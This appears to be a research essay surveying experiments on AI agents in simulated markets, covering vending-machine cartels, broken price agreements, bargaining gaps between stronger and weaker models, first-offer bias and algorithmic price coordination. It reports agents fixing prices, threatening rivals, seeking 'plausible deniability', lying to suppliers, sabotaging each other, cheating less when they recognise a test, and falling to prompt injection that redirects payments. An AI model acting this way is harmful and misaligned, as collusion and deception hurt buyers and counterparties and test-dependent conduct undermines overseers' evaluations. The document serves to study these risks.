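The longest series of tests in which agents can make and break agreements comes from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety. The first, *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025), tested whether a language model, working alone, could run a simulated vending machine business over a long period. In the current version, *Vending-Bench 2*, an agent starts with $500 and has one simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, negotiates with them by email, sets prices and deals with complaints. Vending-Bench Arena puts several such agents at the same location. They can email and trade with each other, but Andon Labs scores each one individually.

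The first prominent cartel dates from February 2026. According to the unofficial site Claude World, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 organised a price-fixing agreement on its own initiative and recruited all three competitors, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

In May, Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that Opus 4.8, two models later, still joined cartels, though less often. In one game, an Opus 4.8 agent wondered whether a rival might report it for collusion, decided that the simulation allowed price coordination, and accepted a proposal. It then raised the prices of its main drinks by about 34 per cent and later noted that the agreement had "held perfectly". Opus 4.8 frequently threatened a price war against agents that dropped below the agreed price. It warned one such agent that the agent "would bleed out first", because Opus 4.8 and its partner had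 larger reserves. Because the agents could talk, they could announce a punishment in advance instead of leaving a rival to discover it.

Claude Fable 5, which followed in June, was the only model to propose price fixing in the five Arena games that Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 never did. In one game, Fable 5 first ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered proposing an agreement that could pass as "market stabilization" and leave it with "plausible deniability".

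Because five games is a small sample, Andon Labs also ran a separate business simulation, in which Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models had the same tendency to form cartels, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents, which gave it more opportunities to collude. But the share of its emails that were about coordination was also more than twice Opus 4.8's.

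The clearest betrayal came in July, when Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot's Kimi K3 competed in six games. Inc. Russia, a business news site, reports that the agents knew they were writing to other AI systems, but pseudonyms hid their identities. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15 for a drink that cost $1.50 wholesale. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, and the next day it also charged $2.14. Although Sol had broken the agreement first, it then demanded that the simulated management intervene, fine Opus 5 or disqualify it.

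Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in all six games. It tried to divide the market by product and agreed on minimum prices while planning to undercut them on the most profitable items. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. These counts alone don't show that Opus 5 was less likely to keep a given agreement, because a model that makes more agreements has more to break.

Andon Labs' leaderboard lists $11,182 as Opus 5's average balance in the single-agent test, where it had no rivals to collude with. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) gives this figure as Opus 5's average balance in the competition, which wrongly suggests that cartels helped earn it.

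By September, the pattern had changed. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports four games in which none of the three models colluded. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times. But refusing to join cartels did not make it honest. In a run on its own, Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for a soda and told another that it was paying $1.00. The second supplier matched the invented price. (Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or its reasoning shows that it made the number up.)

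The developer whose models collude more has also varied. In the auctions, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more than Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers. In the Arena, Anthropic's models formed most of the reported cartels until Opus 5.5. A firm therefore cannot infer much about a new model from its predecessor or its developer.

### Why the floor at $2.15 did not hold

The example with three sellers and 90 customers shows how little risk Sol faced. While everyone charges $2.15, each seller sells 30 bottles and earns $19.50 a day. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 sells all 90 and earns $57.60 on the first day, $38.10 more. Andon Labs notes that Arena customers almost always choose the cheapest option, so a one-cent cut can take most of the sales.

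Opus 5 could easily detect the price cut from its own sales, which stopped overnight, and it reacted within a day. But the punishment was weak. If both rivals match $2.14, each seller earns $19.20 a day, only 30 cents less than before the cut, so it would take 127 such days to cancel out the cheater's gain. Under the threat condition, with one day as a round, matching deters the cut only if the discount factor is above 38.10/38.40, or about 0.992.

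A harsher punishment would have worked better. If the rivals cut their prices to cost, $1.50, the cheater would lose $19.50 a day, and two days would wipe out its gain. The required discount factor would fall to 0.66. But the rivals would lose money too. After the cheater cuts its price to $2.14, a rival can earn $19.20 a day by matching it, or nothing by selling at cost. Agents that care only about their balance will start a price war only if they expect it to protect future agreements, and they can promise to fight and then not do it, just as they can with a promise to keep the price up.

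Matching could still reduce the cheater's profits if it set off further cuts. The sellers might go from $2.14 to $2.13 and eventually close to cost, in an unplanned price war. Sol may also have expected its rivals to break the agreement soon anyway, in which case it gave up very little by going first.

The agents had no outside enforcer. They could file complaints, but the management never acted on any, and it would have been running the cartel if it had enforced the floor. Sol's demand for a fine can be read as an attempt to get a punishment that would cost Sol nothing.

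Opus 5 also gained leverage by becoming a wholesaler. It offered competitors discounts on stock if they kept their retail prices where it wanted them, and threatened a price war if they refused. Fable 5 had planned something similar, hoping to make a competitor dependent on it for supplies. A supplier can punish a single cheater by withdrawing its discount, whereas a price war hurts every agent. The supplier may lose some wholesale business, but it doesn't have to lower its own retail prices.

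Two other features of the Arena make agreements fragile. The game has a known last day, after which nobody can punish cheating. An agreement that covers many products also gives sellers many ways to cheat, such as the price cuts that Opus 5 planned for its most profitable items. A rival that watches only the price of water would miss a cut in the price of cola until it noticed the lost sales.

A price floor also needs every nearby seller to join. If customers buy from the cheapest machine, one seller that stays out can charge just under the agreed price and take the customers without breaking any promise. Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* reports that GPT-5.5 won an Arena round simply by offering lower prices. In Fable 5's games, the model that proposed the cartels finished behind both competitors, although other mistakes could explain this.

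In the auction, each seller could sell only one lot per round, so undercutting could gain it at most one extra sale, however low its price. Asking prices were also public, so the other sellers could see in the next round that someone had cut theirs. These conditions should make a price agreement easier to keep, and asking prices did converge, but buyers would not pay those prices.

Agents do sometimes keep agreements that go against their instructions. In a different experiment, Anthropic told three copies of a model to translate the same program, each into a different language, without mentioning the other agents. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them and sabotaged each other's work. But with Claude Mythos 5, 98 per cent of 120 episodes ended in a truce. In several, the agents agreed to a contest between the three versions, and the losers handed over the program and abandoned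 their own assignments. Although one agent looked for performance measures that seemed neutral but would favour its own language, the losers accepted the result. They had no bank balance to increase by breaking the agreement, which may be why these truces lasted better than the price floors.

### Orders to make money in a simulated market

An agent that proposes a price floor might only be following instructions. The Vending-Bench 2 prompt tells the agent that its main goal is to maximise profit and that only its bank balance at the end of the year will count. The Arena also explicitly permits collaboration. Instructions clearly matter, since the chief executive's threat in the auctions raised the average price by almost $6. But they cannot explain everything, because in the June games Fable 5 proposed cartels, Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 refused, although all three were competing for the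 same kind of score. A firm may well give its own agent a similar goal, so a test without one would be less realistic.

The models also often knew that they were in a simulation, as Andon Labs acknowledges. Knowing this may make a model behave worse than it would in a real market, if it thinks nobody will be harmed, or better, if it thinks somebody is grading its conduct. Fable 5 reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were only part of the simulation. Opus 4.8 once turned down a cartel because it was "probably against the rules", and at times it considered what punishments the designers might have programmed.

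Some evidence suggests that the second effect has become stronger. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave models a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an opening line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Adding the line reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34 to 7 per cent of attempts, but its predecessor, Fable 5.1, still cheated in 53 per cent, down from 57. This was a quick test of a single task unrelated to prices, and peralice calls the findings very tentative.

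Opus 5.5's refusals could therefore partly reflect an awareness of being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, in Anthropic's audits, internal signs that the model was treating the situation as a test were linked to a choice it made in 32 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5 and 36 per cent for Opus 5.5. Such a small difference seems unlikely to explain the change from cartels in all six of Opus 5's games to none in Opus 5.5's four, but the audits did not measure whether awareness made the models behave better or worse. The two models also faced different competitors, so Opus 5.5 may have received fewer tempting proposals.

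Awareness of being tested can also change how well an agent bargains. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news item, reports that Fable 5.2 recognised the single-agent test and remembered details from the paper about it. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was staged and that its trading partners were fake. It placed only small orders, negotiated weakly and paid 40 per cent more for the same goods. Andon Labs attributed its poor result only partly to this caution.

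Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, argues that the results are relevant despite the artificial setting, because nobody has yet shown that current models can reliably tell a game from real life, as people usually can. A direct test would run the same Arena game many times, varying only what the agents are told about the customers and about who is watching. If cartels were just as common when the agents believed real people were paying, the simulation could not be what made price fixing seem acceptable to them.

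## Who loses when bargainers are unequal

A cartel harms buyers as a group, but a single buyer or seller can also lose when the other side's agent bargains better. *Exploitation* means that one side persistently takes more than it would from an equally able counterpart. A researcher can test for it by replacing the weaker agent with a copy of the stronger one and checking whether that side gets better terms.

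Suppose sellers in a market get 7 of every 10 and buyers get 3. If a stronger agent would also get the buyer only 3, the split is an unequal convention. If it would get 5 from the same seller, the seller is exploiting the weaker agent. Fraud relies on a false statement, so it can hurt even a skilled bargainer, who may negotiate an excellent price for a machine that does not work. Breaking a price agreement, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, is closer to fraud. Exploitation and fraud can overlap, as when a newly trained agent won coins from gpt-oss-120b by claiming that scissors beat rock.

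Liang and Xu ran this kind of comparison with two OpenAI models. A GPT-5.2 buyer took 37.9 per cent of the surplus from a GPT-5.2 seller but 52.3 per cent from a seller using the weaker GPT-5-mini. The 14.4-point difference is exploitation. As a seller, GPT-5.2 took only 2.7 points more from GPT-5-mini than from a copy of itself. Most of its advantage as a seller therefore comes from the convention among OpenAI's models that favours sellers.

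The weaker model lost much more as a seller than as a buyer. *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) found a similar asymmetry. With GPT-3.5 on the other side, the average price reduction varied by at most 2.6 percentage points across buyer models, but by up to 14.9 across seller models.

### An office market with two kinds of agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long trial in December 2025 in which 69 Anthropic employees let language models trade their belongings for them. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell, at what prices, and how their agent should bargain. The answers went into the agent's prompt, along with a budget of $100. The agents then posted offers and haggled in a workplace chat program, and nobody could intervene.

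Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. Only one market, an all-Opus one, was real, and its 186 deals were worth just over $4,000. Participants learned which market was real, and how the markets differed, only after completing a survey.

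Sellers represented by Opus got $2.68 more on average for the same item than sellers represented by Haiku, and buyers represented by Opus paid $2.45 less. Because these are average effects, it is fairer to compare them with the average price of $20.05 than with the median of $12. The seller's gain was 13 per cent of the average price and the buyer's was 12 per cent. People also completed about two more deals when Opus represented them.

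Opus sellers averaged $24.18 from Haiku buyers and $18.63 from Opus buyers. The $5.55 gap probably overstates the exploitation, because the two kinds of pair traded different items. The $2.45 estimate adjusts for this difference, but Anthropic warns that its adjusted figures may still be too high if Opus agents were better at finding promising deals.

Opening prices may explain part of the advantage. Opus asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby, and competing buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku asked $40 for the same ruby and sold it for $35. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) found that higher opening prices generally led to higher final prices, and that smaller models, such as GPT-4o-mini, sometimes took back concessions, which made their limits less believable.

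### What participants noticed

Participants rated each deal from 1 (unfair to one party) to 7 (unfair to the other). Deals by Opus agents averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. These averages alone are weak evidence of how fair people found the deals, because if the two ends of the scale stood for the buyer and the seller, the ratings of an agent that sold high and bought low would cancel out. But people were not significantly more satisfied with Opus's deals than with Haiku's.

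In the survey, participants also ranked their results from the four markets. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. Such a split could easily occur by chance, but with so few people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for statistical significance. Many people may therefore still have noticed a difference. The result does suggest that the difference was hard to see, since participants could compare their results side by side, which real customers can seldom do.

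Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on its chance of selling or on what it paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic controlled for asking prices, the difference was not significant. The prices people gave their agents therefore seem to have mattered more than the tone they requested. This may hold only for brief instructions, since the longer prompts in the MIT competition made a large difference. Anthropic also notes that a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra found effects of prompting.

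Anthropic assigned the models at random, so differences between people cannot explain the price gap. But the participants were volunteers from a single company, trading with colleagues and spending money their employer gave them. One asked his agent to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler". The gap could be larger when a firm has built its agent to win against strangers, or smaller for goods with well-known prices.

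### Accepting the first offer

An agent can also get a poor deal by agreeing too soon. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which assistant agents, acting for customers, bought meals or building services from agents representing businesses. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Assistants could search for businesses, message them, receive offers and pay.

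Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as live music. An order that met every requirement was worth twice the average price of its items, and any other order was worth nothing. For example, a suitable meal with an average price of $11 is worth $22, so a customer who pays $10 for it gains $12. If the customer required live music and the restaurant has none, they lose the $10.

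When the search returned the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain. But when the researchers tested three competing offers, the first to arrive won 60 to 100 per cent of the time, and the third rarely won. Bansal and colleagues put the advantage of speed over quality at 10 to 30 times. In at least one case it was only 4.5 times, as GPT-4.1 chose the first contractor's offer 60 per cent of the time and the third 13.3 per cent.

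These ratios measure how rarely agents wait, but they don't show how much agents would have gained by waiting. If all the offers are equally good, an agent loses nothing by taking the first. But suppose three restaurants each quote a price equally likely to fall anywhere from $8 to $14. The first quote averages $11 and the cheapest of the three averages $9.50, so an agent that never compares them overpays by $1.50 on average. Sellers could make this worse, since a business that expects to win by answering first has little reason to quote a low price.

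Another result suggests that haste does harm customers. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o, 44 per cent with GPT-5 (at minimal reasoning) and 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4. Bansal and colleagues suspect that the assistants contacted more unsuitable businesses and then accepted early offers from them.

The researchers also let businesses put manipulative text in their descriptions, such as invented awards, fake reviews, warnings about rivals and prompt injection. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted nearly all of it. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly did too, although strong prompt injection sometimes worked on Gemini. GPT-4o, gpt-oss-20b and the small Qwen3-4B were much more vulnerable, and prompt injection often redirected all their payments to the manipulator. Stronger models were thus better at resisting manipulation,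 but they could still accept offers too quickly. Both Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o took the first offer every time in some tests.

### Order effects in newer models

No published study appears to have repeated the test of arrival order with newer models. A later Microsoft talk on *Magentic Marketplace* put the share of agents that took the first offer at 80 to 100 per cent but reported no results for newer models. More recent studies have mostly tested the order of options on a list, which the agent can see all at once.

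In *PriceBench*, Kireyev (2026) had 28 models choose between hotels, showing each set of options in two orders. Five small or older models chose the first hotel 88 to 100 per cent of the time, whatever it offered. The other 23 responded to the hotels themselves. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) found that order mattered much more when two listings were identical. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini chose the first about 72 percentage points more often than the second. Yet both models were among the most sensitive to price in Kireyev's test, so they may use position mainly to break ties. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) also reports that AI shoppers strongly favour the first option.

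An agent that contacts more partners can still do badly if it uses their offers poorly. In *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent could talk to several buyers before agreeing to a deal. GPT-5.1 without reasoning talked to only 1.1 buyers on average. With high reasoning it talked to 3.8, but sold to the buyer with the highest budget only 46.5 per cent of the time. An agent trained for this task by reinforcement learning talked to 2.4 buyers on average, but was better at finding the best one because it delayed agreement while it compared their offers.

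### The argument that inequality will grow unnoticed

Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Inequality*, distinguish three sources of unequal outcomes: whether people have agents at all, how good the agents are, and how many each person can use. They argue that agents differ from earlier tools because they compete directly with each other on their users' behalf. Combined with the results of Project Deal, this suggests the following argument:

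1. Better agents get better deals.
2. People with worse agents do not notice that they are losing.
3. Because they do not notice, they do not switch to better agents.
4. Richer people and firms start with better agents, so the gap between rich and poor widens unnoticed.

Stronger models bargain better within some model families, as with Opus and Haiku, but not reliably across companies. A Gemini 3 Pro buyer took 53.9 per cent of the surplus when the seller was also Gemini 3 Pro, and 79 per cent when the seller was Qwen3-Max, another top-tier model. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) found that the small GPT-4.1-nano often took the whole surplus as a seller, while GPT-4o-mini did poorly even from a strong position. People who buy the most expensive model may therefore not get the best bargainer.

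Even between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, the patience set in the prompts mattered more than the difference in ability. Changing the patience settings moved the buyer's share by about 40 percentage points, while swapping the models' roles moved it by about 17. Language models also used their advantages less than theory predicts. When copies of the same model negotiated and the seller was far more patient, the buyer's predicted equilibrium share was about 13 per cent, but buyers got 40.2 per cent. This tendency towards even splits protects the weaker side for now, but developers could remove it through training.

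The evidence for the second premise is one small survey about second-hand goods, which rarely have a clear market price. But a firm that buys the same part every month can compare the price it pays with other suppliers' prices. Outsiders can also compare agents. In Kireyev's test, the average price of the chosen hotel ranged from $247 to $393, depending on the model. The models that chose more expensive hotels also tended to put more weight on quality, so their higher prices don't prove that they got worse deals.

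No experiment has tested the third premise. People may upgrade without noticing any loss, for example because a newer model is better at other work. They may also notice a loss but not upgrade because of the cost. If a better agent costs $20 more a month and saves 12 per cent on every purchase, it pays for itself only when its user spends more than about $167 a month through it. A large buyer would gain far more from the same upgrade than a small one, so inequality could grow even if everybody knew exactly what they were losing.

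### Cheaper models and the gap that remains

One reply is that access to strong models is getting cheaper. Sharp and colleagues note that the cost of running models has fallen and that a cheap agent may be good enough for most purposes. Consumer agents could then compare prices and spot deceptive offers for people who cannot do so now. But this may not answer the argument if an agent needs to be better than its counterpart, rather than good in absolute terms.

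Avoiding a contract that loses money is an absolute skill, meaning that an agent doesn't have to be better than its counterpart to do it. In Liang and Xu's negotiations, the money-losing deals came mostly from two older models without reasoning. GPT-4o-mini was involved in such deals 36.2 per cent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B 20 per cent, compared with 2.9 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was in the same tier but could reason. As reasoning models get cheaper, they should therefore prevent many of these losses, as should a simple program that checks the profit before an agent agrees. Resistance to prompt injection is similar, except that attackers will also improve.

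How two parties divide a surplus depends partly on their relative skill. GPT-5-mini could avoid loss-making contracts and still lose out to GPT-5.2 as a seller. If every model improved by the same amount, the poorest users would stop making bad mistakes but might still get the smaller share. Large firms could also run many agents at once to search for better deals, though Sharp and colleagues report that the benefit of adding agents can fall steeply when the agents are all alike.

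People with weaker agents can get a smaller share and still do better than they would without an agent. Project Deal compared Haiku with Opus, but not with people who bargained for themselves or did not trade. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) leaves open whether inequality between agents would be more troubling than existing kinds of inequality, and suggests that agents could reduce the power online platforms have over their users. It mentions proposals to give everyone a basic agent or to match agents of similar ability, but says an easy solution is unlikely. Matching would stop a consumer's weak agent from trading with a firm's stronger one, even if that firm is the only seller of what the consumer wants.

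### Learning, leaving and reputation

Neither Anthropic's Project Deal nor Bansal and colleagues' Magentic Marketplace shows what happens when the same parties keep trading. Project Deal lasted a week, and the agents in Magentic Marketplace did not learn from past deals.

A weaker agent may learn little from its losses, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did without a simulated opponent. Learning can even leave it worse off, since ShapeLLM taught its partners to give way. A developer can correct a weakness through training, as the agent trained for multi-buyer markets shows, but an ordinary user cannot retrain a commercial model.

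Leaving is a stronger defence, and it works even if the weaker side notices its losses only occasionally. Suppose a supplier earns 10 per deal on fair terms and 12.5 by exploiting a customer, with a discount factor of 0.9. Fair dealing is worth 10/0.1 = 100. If the customer leaves for good with probability q after each exploitative deal, exploitation is worth 12.5/(0.1 + 0.9q). This is more than 100 only if q is below about 0.028, so a 1-in-35 chance of leaving after each exploitative deal is enough to make exploitation less profitable than fair dealing. The calculation assumes that the customer has somewhere better to go and that the supplier anticipates the loss. An agent that accepts the first offer loses this protection because it never discovers the alternatives.

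Reputation deters fraud better than it deters exploitation. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o agents traded goods whose quality only the seller knew before the sale. Buyers learned the quality afterwards and rated the seller. Sellers still lied when ratings were the only deterrent, but they lied less when they could offer a warranty backed by a deposit, which they lost if a buyer proved their claim false.

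The deposit can make lying less profitable than honesty. Suppose a good product sells for 10 and costs 6 to make, while a bad one costs 3. An honest seller earns 4. A seller that passes off the bad product as good earns 7, but only 2 if it also loses a deposit of 5. A bad rating takes no money from the seller immediately, and other buyers see it only after a delay. Ratings also stop deterring sellers that are about to leave the market. Lei and colleagues cite a study of eBay in which negative feedback rose by 44 per cent before sellers left.

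Reputation may not protect a buyer who overpays by $2.45, because the seller made no false claim and the buyer may still leave a good rating. It can also hurt the weaker side, since a partner that sees an agent's past deals can learn how readily it gives in. A firm can use this kind of knowledge even against a customer it has never met, if it has already bargained with thousands of other customers' agents running on the same language model.

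## Whether outcomes can be predicted when partners, memory or prompts change

A firm that leaves its pricing to an agent may want to predict the agent's next price, the price the whole market will settle on, and what will happen if a rival switches to another model. These are separate forecasts, and a group's behavior can be hard to predict even when the behavior of an agent in it is entirely predictable.

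In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) had four sellers set prices for 200 rounds in the pricing game described earlier, without exchanging messages. With four sellers, the competitive price is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek's Flash model. Each model used as little reasoning as its developer allows, and Lee ran each kind of market 20 times.

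Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50, in all 220 cases for each model, but markets that opened identically could still end differently. Of the 20 markets with four Gemini sellers, 16 ended near the monopoly profit and four stayed at 3.00, where each seller earned less than half of what it would have earned by competing. The agents in those four markets described the price as a stable cooperative equilibrium. About half of the markets with four DeepSeek sellers settled near the competitive price, and about half settled between 1.6 and 2.2. Because outcomes split in this way, hardly any market ended close to the average across runs.

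An observer who has seen 100 rounds of a market can forecast the rest much better than one who knows only which model the sellers use, provided that nothing else changes. Among markets with four DeepSeek sellers, the correlation between a market's profit rank in rounds 51 to 100 and its rank in rounds 151 to 200 was 0.79, where 1 would mean that the ranking stayed the same. Among markets with four Claude sellers, it was 0.98.

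### Adding sellers

Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, changed one thing at a time in the same game. Their agents ran on a 32-billion-parameter open model from DeepSeek, and the prompt gave a discount factor of 0.95. Each condition had ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds, and a run ended early if all prices stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds.

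They report prices 22 per cent above the competitive level with two sellers, 36 per cent with three, 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. But they measure all four against 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. As more sellers join, the competitive price falls and the monopoly price rises. The last three columns below use the demand formula to correct for this.

| Sellers | Average price | Above 1.47 | Competitive price for this number | Above that price | Price index |
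|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 22% | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 36% | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 11% | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 3% | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

The five-seller markets never converged. For these markets, Keppo and colleagues report only the lowest price in round 1,000, so the average price was probably higher. Five sellers therefore coordinated less than two did, but they were not close to competing.

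Theory predicts that high prices are harder to sustain with more sellers. The fall from three sellers to five fits this, as does the increase in the time markets took to converge, from 195 rounds with two sellers to 542 with four. The rise from two sellers to three does not fit. A price of 2.00 is exactly the monopoly price for three sellers, but it is also a round number and twice the cost, so the agents may have settled on it without working out the monopoly price.

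### Mixing different kinds of agent

Keppo and colleagues also paired agents that differed. When one agent was instructed that only the current round counted, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.62. When one agent could not see its rival's past prices, the average fell to 1.58. Pairing the model with a version less than half its size lowered the average only to 1.78, but the pair took 458 rounds to converge. The larger model mostly held its price steady, and the smaller one gradually came to follow it.

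They conclude that such differences make collusion fragile. But two impatient agents charged 1.47 and two patient ones 1.80, so a mixed pair might be expected to charge about 1.64, the midpoint. It charged 1.62. The price fell because one seller had become more competitive, and the difference between the sellers seems to have had little further effect. In a smaller test with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, two patient agents charged 2.31 and two impatient ones 1.05, while a mixed pair charged 2.00, well above the midpoint of 1.68 and also above the monopoly price of 1.92.

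Pairing a language model with a Q-learner gives stronger evidence that mixing agents can disrupt high prices. The researchers first trained Q-learners against each other, then paired one with a language model. These pairs never converged. Their lowest price in round 1,000 averaged 1.51 if the Q-learner had stopped learning and 1.58 if it was still learning. Both kinds of agent can reach about 1.80 when paired with their own kind, judging by Tran and Yu's Q-learners in the same game. In one run, the language model held its price at 1.59 to encourage stability, but the Q-learner kept changing its price, and the language model eventually cut its own to 1.51. The Q-learner had learned how to respond to another Q-learner, and it did not respond the same way to a steady price from the language model.

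Lee compared mixed markets with the average of the corresponding single-model markets. In the next table, a market counts as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

| Four sellers | Average price | Profit index | Average of the single-model markets | Settled, of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 2.29 | 0.72 | – | 19 |
| Claude only | 1.91 | 0.79 | – | 19 |
| DeepSeek only | 1.51 | 0.24 | – | 14 |
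| GPT only | 2.62 | −0.15 | – | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.48 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 2.06 | 0.35 | 0.29 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | 1.55 | −0.04 | 0.32 | 3 |
| DeepSeek and GPT | 1.55 | −0.11 | 0.04 | 2 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 5 |

In GPT-only markets, prices usually drifted so far above the monopoly level that many buyers left, so the sellers' low profits do not mean that they competed.

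Across all markets, mixing models had no significant effect on profits. Whether it raises or lowers them seems to depend on which models are present. Gemini opens with the highest prices and makes most of its changes in the first 30 rounds. After that, Gemini and Claude rarely change their prices, so the market tends to stay at the level it has reached, which is usually high when Gemini is present. In markets with Claude and DeepSeek, prices start lower, and DeepSeek's early cuts pull them down further before Claude stops adjusting. GPT-5 nano keeps moving its price slightly towards its rivals' prices, and the rivals respond, so prices keep changing. Two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling.

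This explanation is tentative, because none of the effects in the two-model markets remains significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, and the effect of combining Gemini with GPT changed sign between the first ten runs and the second ten. The fall in profits with one seller of each model is better supported. It was nearly the same in both batches, though it remained significant after the correction on only one of two tests.

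The two studies reach different conclusions mainly because they varied different things. Keppo and colleagues changed an agent's goal, what it could see or how it learned. Lee gave every seller the same goal and information and changed only the model. Keppo and colleagues' closest test to Lee's paired a large and a small language model, and prices stayed high there too. The studies also used different baselines, as Keppo and colleagues compared mixed pairs with the most collusive pair, while Lee compared mixed markets with an average. Neither result supports a general rule that variety among agents lowers prices.

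A regulator also cannot forecast a mixed market by testing each model alone and averaging the results. In Lee's seven mixed markets, such a forecast would have missed the actual profit index by 0.22 on average, more than a fifth of the distance between competition and monopoly.

### Who earns the profit

A seller that keeps prices high can earn less than its rival. When Gemini and DeepSeek shared a market, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers 1.79. DeepSeek's price was only six cents lower, but it drew enough buyers to give DeepSeek a profit index of 0.87, against 0.59 for Gemini. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

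Such a gap lasts only if the more expensive seller tolerates it. After round 30, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini sellers lowered their own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time, and Claude sellers 18 per cent. These agents thus seem to enforce high prices weakly, if at all, although Lee did not test this by forcing price cuts. Economists have long described a similar pattern among human firms, in which a price leader keeps its price up and loses sales to followers that charge slightly less.

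The ranking shifted when there was one seller of each model, with Claude slightly ahead of DeepSeek. A ranking that depends on opening prices could also change with the next version of any of these models.

### Rewriting the prompt

A firm can change its agent's behaviour without changing the model. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, without explaining how, their average price fell from 2.31 to 1.04, barely above cost. Even a change that should make no difference can matter. When Tran and Yu multiplied all money amounts by ten, Qwen3-8B's price index fell by almost half.

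Firms may also let software write the prompt. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, Tian (2026) had two GPT-5.2 agents with the same prompt compete in four simulated markets for 30 rounds each. Another language model then read the records and rewrote the shared advice in the prompt. Tian required it to write general strategies without specific prices and forbade it to use the prompt as a secret channel between the agents. After three rewrites, Tian tested the prompt in four new markets with different demand.

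The rewriting did not significantly change total profit, but the agents' prices became steadier and their profits more equal. For example, suppose a monopolist would earn 34 from each product. Two agents that earn 40 and 20 are on average 10 away from that figure, while two that earn 30 each have the same total but are only 4 away. Tian used this kind of distance to measure coordination, and it was significantly smaller after the third rewrite than before the first. The agents behaved similarly in the new markets.

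The first rewrite advised agents to consider their price relative to the competitor's. The second added that when a competitor's prices drift upward, an agent should follow while keeping a stable gap. The third told agents to avoid charging exactly the same price, to keep experiments short, and to return quickly to a position that had worked. Two agents that follow the same advice can anticipate each other more easily, even though none of it mentions an agreement.

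Tian says the rewriting model was meant to raise aggregate profit. If this means the two sellers' combined profit, a cartel would have the same goal, so steadier coordination is less surprising. Both agents also always received the new prompt together. That could happen if competitors bought the same pricing tool, but a firm that optimised only its own prompt might get a very different result. The statistical evidence is one of several comparisons and comes from four markets.

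### After the reward ends or a partner leaves

*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) tests whether a group abandons an unwanted practice once the reward that produced it is removed. Two agents repeatedly check each other's work under a rule that requires more evidence than they can send, while a reward usually favours approving the work anyway. A round counts as collusive if both approve. Fresh agents that never receive a reward follow the rule and reject the work, so any approval after the reward is removed must come from what the agents learned earlier.

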